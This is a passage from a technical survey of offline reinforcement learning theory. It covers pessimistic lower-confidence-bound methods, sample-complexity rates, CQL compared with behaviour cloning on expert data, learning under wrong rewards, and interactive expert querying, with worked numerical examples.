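Without a penalty, the same argument bounds the learner's loss by $b(a)+b(\hat a)$, where $b(\hat a)$ is the uncertainty about the action the learner picked. Only data on all the actions can keep $b(\hat a)$ small, because the learner might pick any of them. The penalty replaces $b(\hat a)$ with a second $b(a)$.

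In the bandit with a thousand alternatives and $\delta=0.1$, an action with one record has a penalty of 2.2 and a score of at most −1.2. The best action has about 910 records and a score of 0.43, so LCB picks it.

The 100 records from the running example, again with $\delta=0.1$, give these scores:

| Action | Records | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
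| B | 20 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The learner picks A, and we can be 90% confident that A earns at least 0.34. If the recorded means are the true ones, A earns 0.1 less per decision than B, which is well within the loss of up to 0.64 that the bound allows. With the same means and shares, the learner would switch to B at about 256 records.

LCB also avoids the error that C's lucky record caused in BCQ's tabular rule. C's single record has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.43, so C scores −0.43, far below the others.

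### From the penalty to a rate

If the behaviour policy takes action $a$ with probability $1/C$, about $N/C$ of the $N$ records show it. Rashidinejad and colleagues require $N\ge 8C\log(1/\delta)$, which makes it likely that at least half of that number actually appears. The loss against $a$ is then at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For an action with a coefficient of 5, three actions in total and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.9 with 100 records and 0.09 with 10,000. The number of actions matters only through the logarithm. Against the best action, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, and the learner does not need to know $C^*$ to achieve it.

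When $C^*\ge2$, no learner can improve on this guarantee by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In a problem with two actions, one of which makes up a fraction $1/C^*$ of the $N$ records, the data determine that action's mean reward only to within about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. The records therefore look nearly the same whether the action is slightly better or slightly worse than the other, and any learner will do badly in one of the two cases. The argument fails when $C^*<2$, because the best action then has the most records and simple imitation can find it.

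### Many steps

To stop overestimates from spreading to earlier steps, Jin and colleagues apply the penalty at every step. Their pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step $H$. At each step $h$ it does the following:

1. Estimate the Bellman update for every pair from the records, using the estimated value $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the next state.
2. Subtract $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, a bound on the error of that estimate. The bounds must hold for all pairs and steps together with high probability.
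3. Clip the result to the range of possible returns, from 0 to $H-h+1$.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as $\hat V_h$.

The loss against a policy $\pi$ is then at most twice the sum of the penalties that $\pi$ would meet on its own path:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The inequality from Jiang and Xie explains why. It has one average over the comparator's state-action pairs and another over the learned policy's, and older proofs needed all-policy coverage to bound the second. A pessimistic estimate $f$ is never above its own Bellman update $\mathcal Tf$, so the second average is never positive and can be dropped. On the comparator's pairs, $f$ is below $\mathcal Tf$ by at most twice the penalty.

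Suppose 1,000 patients each receive two treatments in turn, and only the second earns a reward, between 0 and 1. Half start with treatment X and half with Y. After X, all 500 receive the same second treatment, with a mean reward of 0.5. After Y, 490 receive P, with a mean of 0.4, and ten receive Q, with a mean of 0.8. Value iteration without a penalty recommends Y and then Q.

With Hoeffding penalties for the five pairs and $\delta=0.1$, the second-step scores are 0.43 for the treatment after X, 0.33 for P and 0.32 for Q. Each first treatment has another penalty of 0.07, so X scores 0.36 and Y scores 0.26, and the learner starts with X. The weak evidence for Q lowers Y's score, even though Y itself has 500 records. The guarantee limits the loss against "Y, then P" to 0.27. The limit against "Y, then Q" is 1.10, which is uninformative because no policy could lose that much.

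Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, including by improving the behaviour policy during collection, but they assume that the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Medical records can violate this assumption if physicians chose treatments partly based on something they saw in the patient but did not record.

### The rate for Markov decision processes

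Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a similar method, VI-LCB, for discounted problems with $S$ states. It splits the $N$ records into about $\log N/(1-\gamma)$ parts and uses a fresh part for each round of value iteration. The fresh records are independent of the value function from the previous round, so the penalty only has to bound the error for that one function. Without the split, their proof would have to cover every possible value function, which would multiply the required data by another factor of $S$. VI-LCB also keeps the old value and action in a state whenever an update would lower the value.

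Its average loss against the optimal policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}},$$

ignoring logarithms. The numerator comes from adding up the penalties along the optimal policy's path. A pair's penalty shrinks with the square root of its share of the data, and this share is at least $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)/C^*$. Since the optimal policy needs only one action per state, the sum is

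$$\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}}=\sqrt{C^*}\sum_s\sqrt{d^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))}\;\le\;\sqrt{S\,C^*}.$$

The number of actions does not appear in the bound. The horizon enters it in three ways: errors accumulate over $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, each penalty is proportional to the largest possible return, which is also $1/(1-\gamma)$, and splitting the data leaves each round with about a $1-\gamma$ fraction of the records. Together these give a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-5/2}$, which is the fifth power inside the square root.

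They also proved that, for $C^*$ well above 1, every learner loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$ in some problem. The two results differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the number of records needed, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. They suspected that a better penalty and variance reduction would close this gap.

### Closing the gap

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap without variance reduction, by making two changes to VI-LCB. The first is to reuse all the records in every round, which removes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This makes the value function depend on the records, and the proof has to handle that dependence. The second is a Bernstein-style penalty, which removes the other factor. It depends on how much the next state's value varies in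 the records, so a treatment that almost always leads to equally good states gets a smaller penalty than one whose consequences vary widely, even if both have the same number of records.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return, the method needs on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

records, again ignoring logarithms, and Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Take 100 states, $C^*=5$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a target of one unit out of a possible return of 100. The 2021 rate gives 5 trillion records and the new one 500 million.

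Earlier methods with variance reduction had reached the same formula, but only above a minimum amount of data. For discounted problems that minimum was of order $SC^*/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is again 5 trillion in this example. The method of Li and colleagues has no such minimum, and it can work with far fewer records than it would take to estimate all the transition probabilities accurately, because only the parts of the model that affect the optimal policy have to be right.

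They also relax the coverage requirement slightly. Their clipped coefficient caps $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ in the ratio at $1/S$. If the optimal policy spends half its time in one of 100 states and 5% of the records show the right action there, the ordinary ratio for that pair is 10 and the clipped ratio is 0.2. So a frequently visited state still needs plenty of records, but its share of the data doesn't have to match its share of the visits.

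"Optimal" here refers only to how the requirement scales. The proof by Li and colleagues uses a constant of about 3 million in front of the formula, while their lower bound uses 1/25,088, so the true requirement could lie anywhere in between.

Both versions of VI-LCB estimate transition probabilities first, whereas CQL modifies Q-learning, which doesn't. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for tabular Q-learning. Their method reads the data once and updates one entry per record. At the $n$-th record of a pair at step $h$, it computes

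$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a)+\eta_n\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')-b_n\big),\qquad \eta_n=\frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

with a penalty $b_n$ proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/n}$. The learning rate $\eta_n$ gives recent records more weight than a plain average would, which helps because the next state's value improves as the method reads more data. A pair without records keeps its starting value of zero.

This method needs on the order of $H^6SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ records for problems with $H$ steps, while the lower bound is $H^4SC^*/\varepsilon^2$. Shi and colleagues reduce the variance of the estimates by holding a reference value function fixed for a stretch of the data and estimating its average effect from many records. Each new record is then needed only to correct the small difference between the reference and the current estimate. This reaches the lower bound when $\varepsilon\le1/H$, which means an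 error of at most 0.01 in a 100-step problem with a maximum return of 100. The result of Li and colleagues holds at every accuracy level.

### Coverage through features

All of these rates contain the number of states, so they give nothing when there are infinitely many. Jin and colleagues also treat linear Markov decision processes, in which the mean reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$. At each step they fit the Bellman update by regularised least squares and use the penalty

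$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=\sum_{\text{records}}\phi\phi^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $\beta$ is of order $dH$ up to a logarithm and $\lambda$ is a small regularisation constant. If every pair has its own feature, $\Lambda_h$ simply holds the counts and the penalty becomes $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+\lambda}$, much as before.

With shared features, records of one action reduce the uncertainty about others. Let A, B and C again be doses of 1, 2 and 3 mg, and suppose the mean reward is a straight line in the dose. Ignoring the regularisation, the 80 records of A and 20 of B make the line's prediction for C about as uncertain as if C had 4.7 records. With the same Hoeffding constant as in the table, C's score is $0.7-0.66=0.04$, so LCB still picks A. With 100 times as many records and the same means, C scores 0.63 and LCB picks it, although nobody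 has received that dose. This choice depends entirely on the straight-line assumption, and a penalty computed from the features stays the same if that assumption is false.

If the data cover the feature directions that the optimal policy uses, the loss with $K$ recorded trajectories is at most of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, however many states there are. Jin and colleagues show that for every learner there is a linear problem in which the loss is at least a constant times the sum of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ along the optimal policy's path, which matches their upper bound except for the factor $\beta$. The only uncertainty a learner cannot avoid is therefore the uncertainty about the optimal policy.

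### Counting records or comparing shares

CQL and LCB both lower the values of poorly supported actions, but CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, while LCB's depends on its number of records. The table shows what happens in the bandit as the dataset grows while the recorded means and shares stay the same. The last column gives the solution of CQL's penalised problem with $\alpha=0.1$.

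| Total records | Score of A | Score of B | LCB picks | CQL's probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.28 | A | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.50 | B | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.57 | B | 0.28 |

With 100 records, CQL's policy earns 0.528 if the recorded means are true, slightly more than LCB's 0.5. With 1,000 records, LCB earns 0.6, and CQL's policy is unchanged. The count-based modification in the appendix of the CQL paper, like LCB, reduces the penalty as the count $n$ grows, but its penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the uncertainty it must cover shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

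The difference between CQL and LCB is largest when a rare action is good. In the earlier variant of the bandit, where C always earns 1 but appears in only 1% of the records, CQL with $\alpha=0.1$ earns 0.544 even with unlimited data. LCB switches to C at around 800 records, when eight of them contain C, and earns 1 from then on.

CQL has a practical advantage over LCB because it doesn't need counts. When a robot's states are continuous, nearly every state-action pair appears in the data once or not at all, so the table version of LCB would treat nearly all of them as unknown. Features solve this problem only if good ones are known, and finding a substitute for counts in neural networks is much harder.

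LCB's penalty needs a suitable scale, just as CQL needs a suitable $\alpha$. The constants in the proofs are far too cautious to use in practice, so someone has to choose a smaller multiplier. VI-LCB's penalty, for example, contains a factor of 2,000 in front of the logarithm. When the logarithm is 10, a pair needs 20,000 records in a single part of the split data before its penalty falls below the largest possible return. In the 100-record bandit, a multiplier below about 0.63 makes LCB choose B instead of A. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns rules for adapting medical treatment over time, found that pessimistic value iteration is highly sensitive to this multiplier even in a toy example.

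### What the guarantee leaves out

Under the new comparator guarantee, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, even if the learner does not know which policies those are.

The bound from the sum of penalties also grows only slightly when the comparison policy occasionally takes unsupported actions. A policy that takes B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time has an infinite concentrability coefficient in the 100 records, but the loss against it is at most $2(0.99\times0.32+0.01\times1)=0.65$, compared with 0.64 for always taking B.

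Against a policy that always takes C, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If C's reward is always 1, LCB never learns this, and it loses 0.5 per decision while it picks A and 0.4 after it switches to B. A learner that picks C with probability 0.4 and B otherwise has a smaller worst-case loss of 0.24, as the two-world calculation showed. But if C's reward is always 0, that learner keeps losing 0.24 against B however many records it has, while LCB's loss against B goes to zero. LCB therefore does reliably well against the covered actions but cannot find a good uncovered one.

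Nobody can compute $C^*$ from the data, but in the bandit the user can compute the bound against any particular action, because $2b(a)$ depends only on the action's count, the number of actions and the chosen confidence level. With several steps this is harder, because the states the comparator visits depend on transition probabilities that can only be estimated from the data.

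## 2021 onward: guarantees from expert data alone

Lower-confidence-bound learning (LCB) nearly matches any policy that the data cover. If one expert made every recorded decision, the data cover only that expert's policy. Suppose all 100 bandit records come from a physician who always prescribes A, and A's mean reward was 0.5. With three actions and $\delta=0.1$, these records determine A's true mean to within about 0.14 and give no information about B or C. A learner that always takes A earns what the expert earns. One that takes another action with probability $p$ could gain or lose up to $0.5p$, and more records from this physician would not show which.

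The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to be close to the expert. If A is the best action, then $C^*=1$ and the learned policy is also near-optimal. The belief that the expert is good has to come from outside the dataset.

The recorded rewards hardly affect the choice. LCB scores an unrecorded action at −1 and A at its recorded mean minus 0.14, so it would pick A even if all 100 rewards had been zero. CQL's penalised problem has the same solution, because its chi-squared penalty is infinite for any policy that takes B or C. Expert data violate CQL's coverage assumption at every state, and in the bandit this makes CQL equivalent to behaviour cloning.

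### The error as C* approaches 1

With more than one state, even a perfect imitator can fail. In a contextual bandit, states arrive one at a time, like patients, and each decision stands alone. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, one record of that state is enough to copy it, so the imitator can only err at states missing from the records. A state that arrives with probability $\rho(s)$ is missing from all $N$ records with probability $(1-\rho(s))^N$. Its expected contribution to the loss is at most $\rho(s)(1-\rho(s))^N$, which never exceeds $1/(eN)$, where $e\approx2.72$. With $S$ states, the total is at most $S/(eN)$. This error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ rate of methods that have to estimate rewards.

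Rashidinejad and colleagues connected the two rates. For $S\ge2$ they proved that LCB's average loss in a contextual bandit is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac SN,$$

ignoring logarithms, and that every learner loses at least this much, up to a constant, in some problem. LCB again achieves this without knowing $C^*$. With 10 states and 10,000 records the formula gives:

| $C^*$ | First term | Second term | Sum |
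|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.064 |

A tenth of a percent of contamination doubles the error. When $C^* \ge 2$, the first term dominates, so the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

The factor $C^*-1$ comes from bounding how often the learner meets a state where it has to compare rewards. At most a share $1-1/C^*$ of the records can show wrong actions. The learner has to compare rewards in states where the right action is less than ten times as common in the data as all the others together. By the definition of $C^*$, the probability of meeting such a state is at most $C^*$ times the share of all records that show the right action there, and so less than $10C^*$ times the share that show wrong actions there. The total probability of these states is therefore at most $10C^*(1-1/C^*)=10(C^*-1)$.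 In every other state, the right action has a much smaller penalty than the other actions, so LCB picks it almost regardless of the rewards.

With a single state the picture changes, because one state cannot be missing from the data. If $C^*<2$, more than half of the records are likely to show the best action, and a learner can simply copy the most frequent one. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the average loss of this rule by

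$$\exp\Big(-N\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\tfrac1{C^*}\big)\Big),$$

where KL compares two coins that land heads with the given probabilities. At $C^*=1.25$, which is the running example's value if A is best, the bound is about $e^{-0.22N}$, or $2\times10^{-10}$ for 100 records. If B is the best action, the same rule picks A forever and loses 0.1 per decision.

No single penalty multiplier is best for LCB at both small and large $C^*$. With a very large multiplier, LCB chooses the most frequent action in the data, and with a multiplier of zero it chooses the action with the highest recorded mean. Theorem 3 in Rashidinejad and colleagues gives a two-action problem with $C^*=1.5$ in which LCB's loss falls exponentially only if the multiplier grows like a power of $N$. In another problem, with $C^*=6$, such a multiplier makes the loss shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

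Copying the majority can also fail once there are two states. Suppose 76% of patients are of a common type and 24% are of a rare type. Of the records, 60.8% show the right treatment for the common type, 19.2% show the right treatment for the rare type, and 20% show one wrong treatment for the rare type. $C^*$ is still 1.25, but the most frequent treatment for the rare type is wrong, and more data from the same source won't correct this. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every $C^*$ between 1 and 2 there are problems where copying the majority loses at least $C^*-1$, however much data there is.

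The theory is less complete for problems with many steps. VI-LCB, the paper's version of value iteration with penalties, reaches a loss of order $S/((1-\gamma)^4N)$, but only if $C^*-1$ is itself of order $1/N$, up to logarithms and the horizon. For larger $C^*$ the proof gives only a rate proportional to $\sqrt{C^*}$, while the lower bound contains $\sqrt{C^*-1}$. An error in the estimated value of the next state may make a common action look worse than a rare one, and the proof does not rule this out in general. The paper conjectures that VI-LCB is optimal for all $C^*$, but checks this only on a small three-step example.

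### Cloning over many steps

Theorists long expected behaviour cloning to do badly on long tasks. If the cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and each error can spoil everything that follows, the loss can grow like $\epsilon H^2$. With $H=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, $\epsilon H^2$ is 10, a tenth of the largest possible return.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra corrected this view in 2024. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate their result. The clone maximises the probability of the recorded actions, summed as logarithms over whole trajectories, within a class $\Pi$ that contains the expert's policy. For an expert who acts deterministically, the loss after $n$ recorded trajectories is then at most of order

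$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies, $\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 trajectories, the bound is 1.6% of $R$, before the constant. For an expert who randomises, the loss is of the order of the square root of that fraction, about 13%. The old analysis treats each step's error separately and assumes the worst about what follows. The new one measures how often the clone's entire trajectory differs from the expert's.

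### What rewards can add to expert data

A user whose expert data include rewards can choose between cloning and offline reinforcement learning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two for tasks where no trajectory earns more than 1 in total, such as tasks that end in success or failure. Writing $H$ for the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ and ignoring logarithms, they bound the loss of cloning by

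$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}$$

and the loss of a conservative learner by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}.$$

The conservative learner is value iteration with a Bernstein-style penalty. They offer it as a theoretical model for methods such as CQL. The first term for cloning is the cost of copying a source that sometimes errs, and it does not shrink with more data. With 100 states, $H=100$ and a million records:

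| $C^*$ | Bound for cloning | Bound for the conservative learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.001 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

At $C^*=1$, every learner loses at least on the order of $SH/N$ in some problem, so no method has a better worst-case rate than cloning. A trajectory of length $H$ contributes $H$ records, so this rate is $S/n$ for $n$ trajectories, which agrees with the horizon-free bound. But Kumar, Hong and their co-authors point out that $C^*$ is rarely exactly 1. Human experts make mistakes, and a task's starting states may differ from those in the data, which raises $C^*$ even if the expert never errs.

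One situation in which rewards should help is a task with few critical states. At a non-critical state, many actions are nearly as good as the best one. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take almost any heading and needs precision only at the doorway. Rewards let a learner settle quickly on any of the good headings, whereas cloning tries to reproduce the particular ones the expert chose. The formal result is weaker than this intuition. It concerns a method that restricts the policy to well-recorded actions, and it assumes that critical states take up at most a fraction $1/H$ of any policy's time. It also assumes a minimum number of records for every state-action pair, which data from a consistent expert never satisfies. Even then, it shows only that the method's loss is at most a constant times cloning's.

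The other situation is a noisy expert, whose occasional mistakes show how to recover. Kumar, Hong and colleagues assume that every pair with an optimal-policy occupancy of at least $b/H$ makes up at least a fraction $b$ of the data. The conservative learner's loss is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}}+\frac{H}{bN}+\sqrt b+\frac{C^*S}{N}.$$

They summarise this as growth with $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for cloning the same amount of clean expert data. Returns here never exceed 1, so the comparison is meaningful only if $N$ is large enough to bring both bounds below 1. With a million records, $H=100$, 5,000 states, $C^*=2$ and $b=0.01$, the bound is 0.22 for the learner with noisy data and 0.5 for the clone of the perfect expert. The assumption is demanding because at most 100 pairs can each make up 1% of a dataset, so the optimal policy must keep returning to a small part of the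 problem.

### Experiments on expert data

The original CQL experiments in 2020 included datasets from fully trained policies. The scores use the D4RL scale, on which the reference expert has 100:

| Expert dataset | Behaviour cloning | SAC, no conservatism | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 107.0 | −1.9 | 104.8 |
| Hopper | 109.0 | 0.7 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d | 125.7 | −0.3 | 153.9 |

Without a penalty, the learner's performance collapses, as in the earlier experiments on extrapolation error. CQL and cloning score about the same on two of the three robots. CQL's 28-point lead on Walker2d is harder to interpret. Cloning scores 125.7 there, so it must have copied a policy better than the reference expert. With four seeds, CQL's lead could be luck or a real gain from using the rewards.

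Kumar, Hong and colleagues ran a broader comparison, mostly with three seeds, on tasks that pay only for success. They tuned CQL with the 2021 workflow, without running any policy. For cloning they reported the best checkpoint of each run, which favours cloning. Success rates in percent:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
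| Robot arm: pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Robot arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Robot arm: open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| AntMaze, medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| AntMaze, medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| AntMaze, large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Robotic hand, door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Robotic hand, pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

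Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on most of these tasks. After tuning, CQL beat cloning on the robot arm by well more than the reported error, but the two methods were indistinguishable on the pen task and the medium maze, and cloning still did better on the door task and the large maze. In the medium maze, CQL outperformed cloning only when the starting positions varied, which is consistent with the argument about $C^*$.

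The last column shows by far the largest effect. CQL received as much data as the clone, but from a noisy scripted expert that often failed. It succeeded about six times as often as the clone on the first task and nearly three times as often on the third. CQL with noisy expert data also clearly beat cloning the expert on seven Atari games, which run for up to 27,000 steps. So a user who can choose how to collect data and can record rewards may do better with imperfect demonstrations than with perfect ones.

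The gridworld experiments agree with the theory's sharpest predictions. Kumar, Hong and colleagues used $10\times10$ grids with one critical state, several, or a cliff edge where every state is critical. Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy. When the starting distribution changed, both conservative methods did much better than cloning.

### Outside the recorded states

All these guarantees concern average return, which can be high even if a few runs end in disaster. In the horizon-free bound, a clone that stays on the expert's path in 98.4% of runs meets the theorem's requirement, whatever happens in the other 1.6%. If the harm from a crash is far greater than the largest reward $R$ in the formula, the bound is of little use for estimating the expected harm.

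A good expert rarely gets into trouble, so its data contain few examples of recovery. A driver who never leaves the lane, for instance, produces no records of steering back into it. If a policy cloned from the expert has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving the recorded states at each step, it will leave them at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs. In the analysis by Kumar, Hong and colleagues, both the clone and the conservative learner act at random once outside those states. Steier concludes more generally that no algorithm can reliably improve on the behaviour policy in a region the data don't cover.

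Pessimism can keep a policy from leaving the data, though it doesn't help a policy that has already left. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, and a pessimistic learner gives any unrecorded state the lowest possible value, −10. In one state, the data contain two actions. The more common one, "left", leads half the time to a place where the recording always stopped, and "right" leads to states with long records. Even if every recorded reward were replaced by zero, the learner would value "right" at 0 and "left" at $0.9\times0.5\times(-10)=-4.5$. It therefore goes right, while a clone goes left most of the time because that is the more common action in the data.

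### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this effect can be strong enough to produce good policies even when the reward is wrong. They used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on the usual benchmark datasets, after changing the rewards to zero, random numbers, or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets the policies were as good as those trained with the true reward, and some beat both the behaviour policy and behaviour cloning.

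Their explanation has two parts. The first is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were solving

$$\max_\pi\;V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c}\le0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\mu(s,a)=0\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $V^\pi_c$ is the discounted number of times the policy leaves the data. The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic learner does well for many reward functions at once, namely those that agree with $\tilde r$ on the data and differ elsewhere. One of these subtracts a large fine for every unrecorded pair. Li, Misra and their co-authors prove this property for several algorithms, including VI-LCB. CQL is not among the ones they name.

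The second part is a property of the data called positive bias. A data distribution is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of wrong rewards if every policy that solves the constrained problem for one of them loses at most $\epsilon$ in true reward. Data from an optimal policy alone are infinitely positively biased, since a policy can stay within them only by following the optimal policy. The bandit gives a finite case. If the data hold A and B, with true means 0.5 and 0.6, and each reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$, LCB picks A and loses 0.1 against B, so $\epsilon=0.1$. Broader coverage makes the outcome worse when the rewards are wrong. If the data also contain many records of C, whose true reward is 0, its flipped reward is 1, so LCB picks C and the loss rises to 0.6.

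Data can have a positive bias without coming from an expert. In one gridworld example, recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava, while a goal state lets the agent stay forever, so long trajectories tend to be good ones. A tabular pessimistic learner reached the goal under all three wrong rewards, but behavior cloning on the same data failed. Data from the simulated Hopper and Walker2d robots has a similar bias because an episode ends when the robot falls.

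The experiments also show where the effect runs out:

- On the expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards. On Hopper's expert data, CQL and IQL, another popular offline method, scored lower than the other three.
- On Walker2d data from weaker policies, CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely. ATAC and PSPI, two methods with proofs of pessimism, generally coped when longer episodes meant higher returns.
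- HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so staying in the data says nothing about quality. Wrong rewards there gave at best roughly what cloning gives.
- Data from many different policies needed a good reward, because there were many ways to stay inside them.

These results make earlier benchmark scores harder to interpret, because an algorithm can score well on some D4RL datasets by staying near the data without learning much from the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest also running each method with wrong rewards and using the result to measure the dataset's bias.

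Their safety result assumes that the data cover only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within those states indefinitely. A sufficiently pessimistic learner then visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the rewards. The behaviour policy need not have been safe, because a user can delete the unsafe transitions first. They tested this on an offline version of Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with marked hazards, by removing every transition with a safety cost and running ATAC and PSPI unchanged. In these results, which they describe as preliminary, performance was comparable to the best specialised safe-learning method on each task, and safety costs were generally low except on the "circle" tasks.

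The second condition is easy to overlook. Deleting all dangerous transitions may leave states from which every recorded action eventually leads outside the dataset, so no policy starting there can stay within the data. The guarantee also assumes that the data cover the optimal policy and that the user knows which states are unsafe.

The robustness can fail if the expert makes occasional errors. Suppose the expert takes A 99% of the time and C, which earns nothing, 1% of the time. A clone earns 0.495 on average, compared with 0.5 for always taking A. With plentiful data and flipped rewards, LCB always takes C and earns zero. The bias can also favor worse outcomes. If hospital records stop when a patient recovers and goes home, and the learner treats the end of the record as missing data, it will prefer treatments that keep patients in hospital. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that with such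 a bias, offline learning may fail even when the reward is right.

### Asking the expert again

The direct remedy for missing recoveries is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do at the states it reaches. DAgger, a 2011 method, adds these answers to the dataset and retrains. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes ways to reduce the expert's labour. ThriftyDAgger asks for help only when several copies of the policy disagree or the task seems likely to fail, and HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over. The survey also cautions that DAgger's error bounds assume the learner can achieve a low loss at the states it visits, and do not guarantee good performance from finite data.

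Long horizons do not hurt behavior cloning when the policy class contains the expert, so the benefit of querying the expert must have another source. Two papers from 2026 give conditions under which querying helps.

Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who acts well with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise follows a noise distribution, while the learner wants to match the clean expert. From recorded trajectories alone, the number needed grows like

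$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}\,\varepsilon},$$

and they show that cloning cannot be improved on here. With 10% noise and 200 steps, a trajectory without any noise occurs less than once in a billion. If the learner can query the same noisy expert at the states it visits, about $H^2\log|\Pi|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2)$ rounds are enough. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 200 steps, the formulas give 17 billion trajectories against 5 million rounds, each times $\log|\Pi|$ and a constant. At 100 steps the recorded data still come out ahead, 0.46 million against 1.2 million. These rates assume that the learner knows the noise. In their experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics with language models, interactive training clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy and roughly matched it otherwise.

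The apparent conflict between this result and the finding that noisy experts help comes from a difference in the data. CQL's robot-arm data included rewards, which made it possible to identify which deviations were mistakes. The imitation learners in the 2026 theory have only actions, so they cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners too small to represent the expert's policy. Such a learner may still be able to represent the expert's Q-function, which need not encode how the expert chooses between equally good actions. The paper proves that in some two-step problems, any offline method still needs a number of expert trajectories proportional to the number of states, even with only two candidate Q-functions to consider. Methods that derive the policy from the Q-functions alone can have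 a loss of at least a quarter however many trajectories they are given, because two actions can look equally good under a candidate Q-function although the expert only ever takes one of them. The learner then splits its choices between the two and ends up in a state that the data doesn't cover.

When the learner can query the expert at the states it visits, their algorithm OVI needs a number of queries that depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions, not on the number of states. They tested it on four simulated control tasks, using an expert network with 64 units per layer. Each learner received 10 expert trajectories or 10 rounds of queries, over 50 seeds. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's but got worse as it shrank, while OVI performed well even with two units per layer. They also show that queries are unnecessary if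 an optimal expert's coverage is broad enough, though they do not consider this condition easy to meet.

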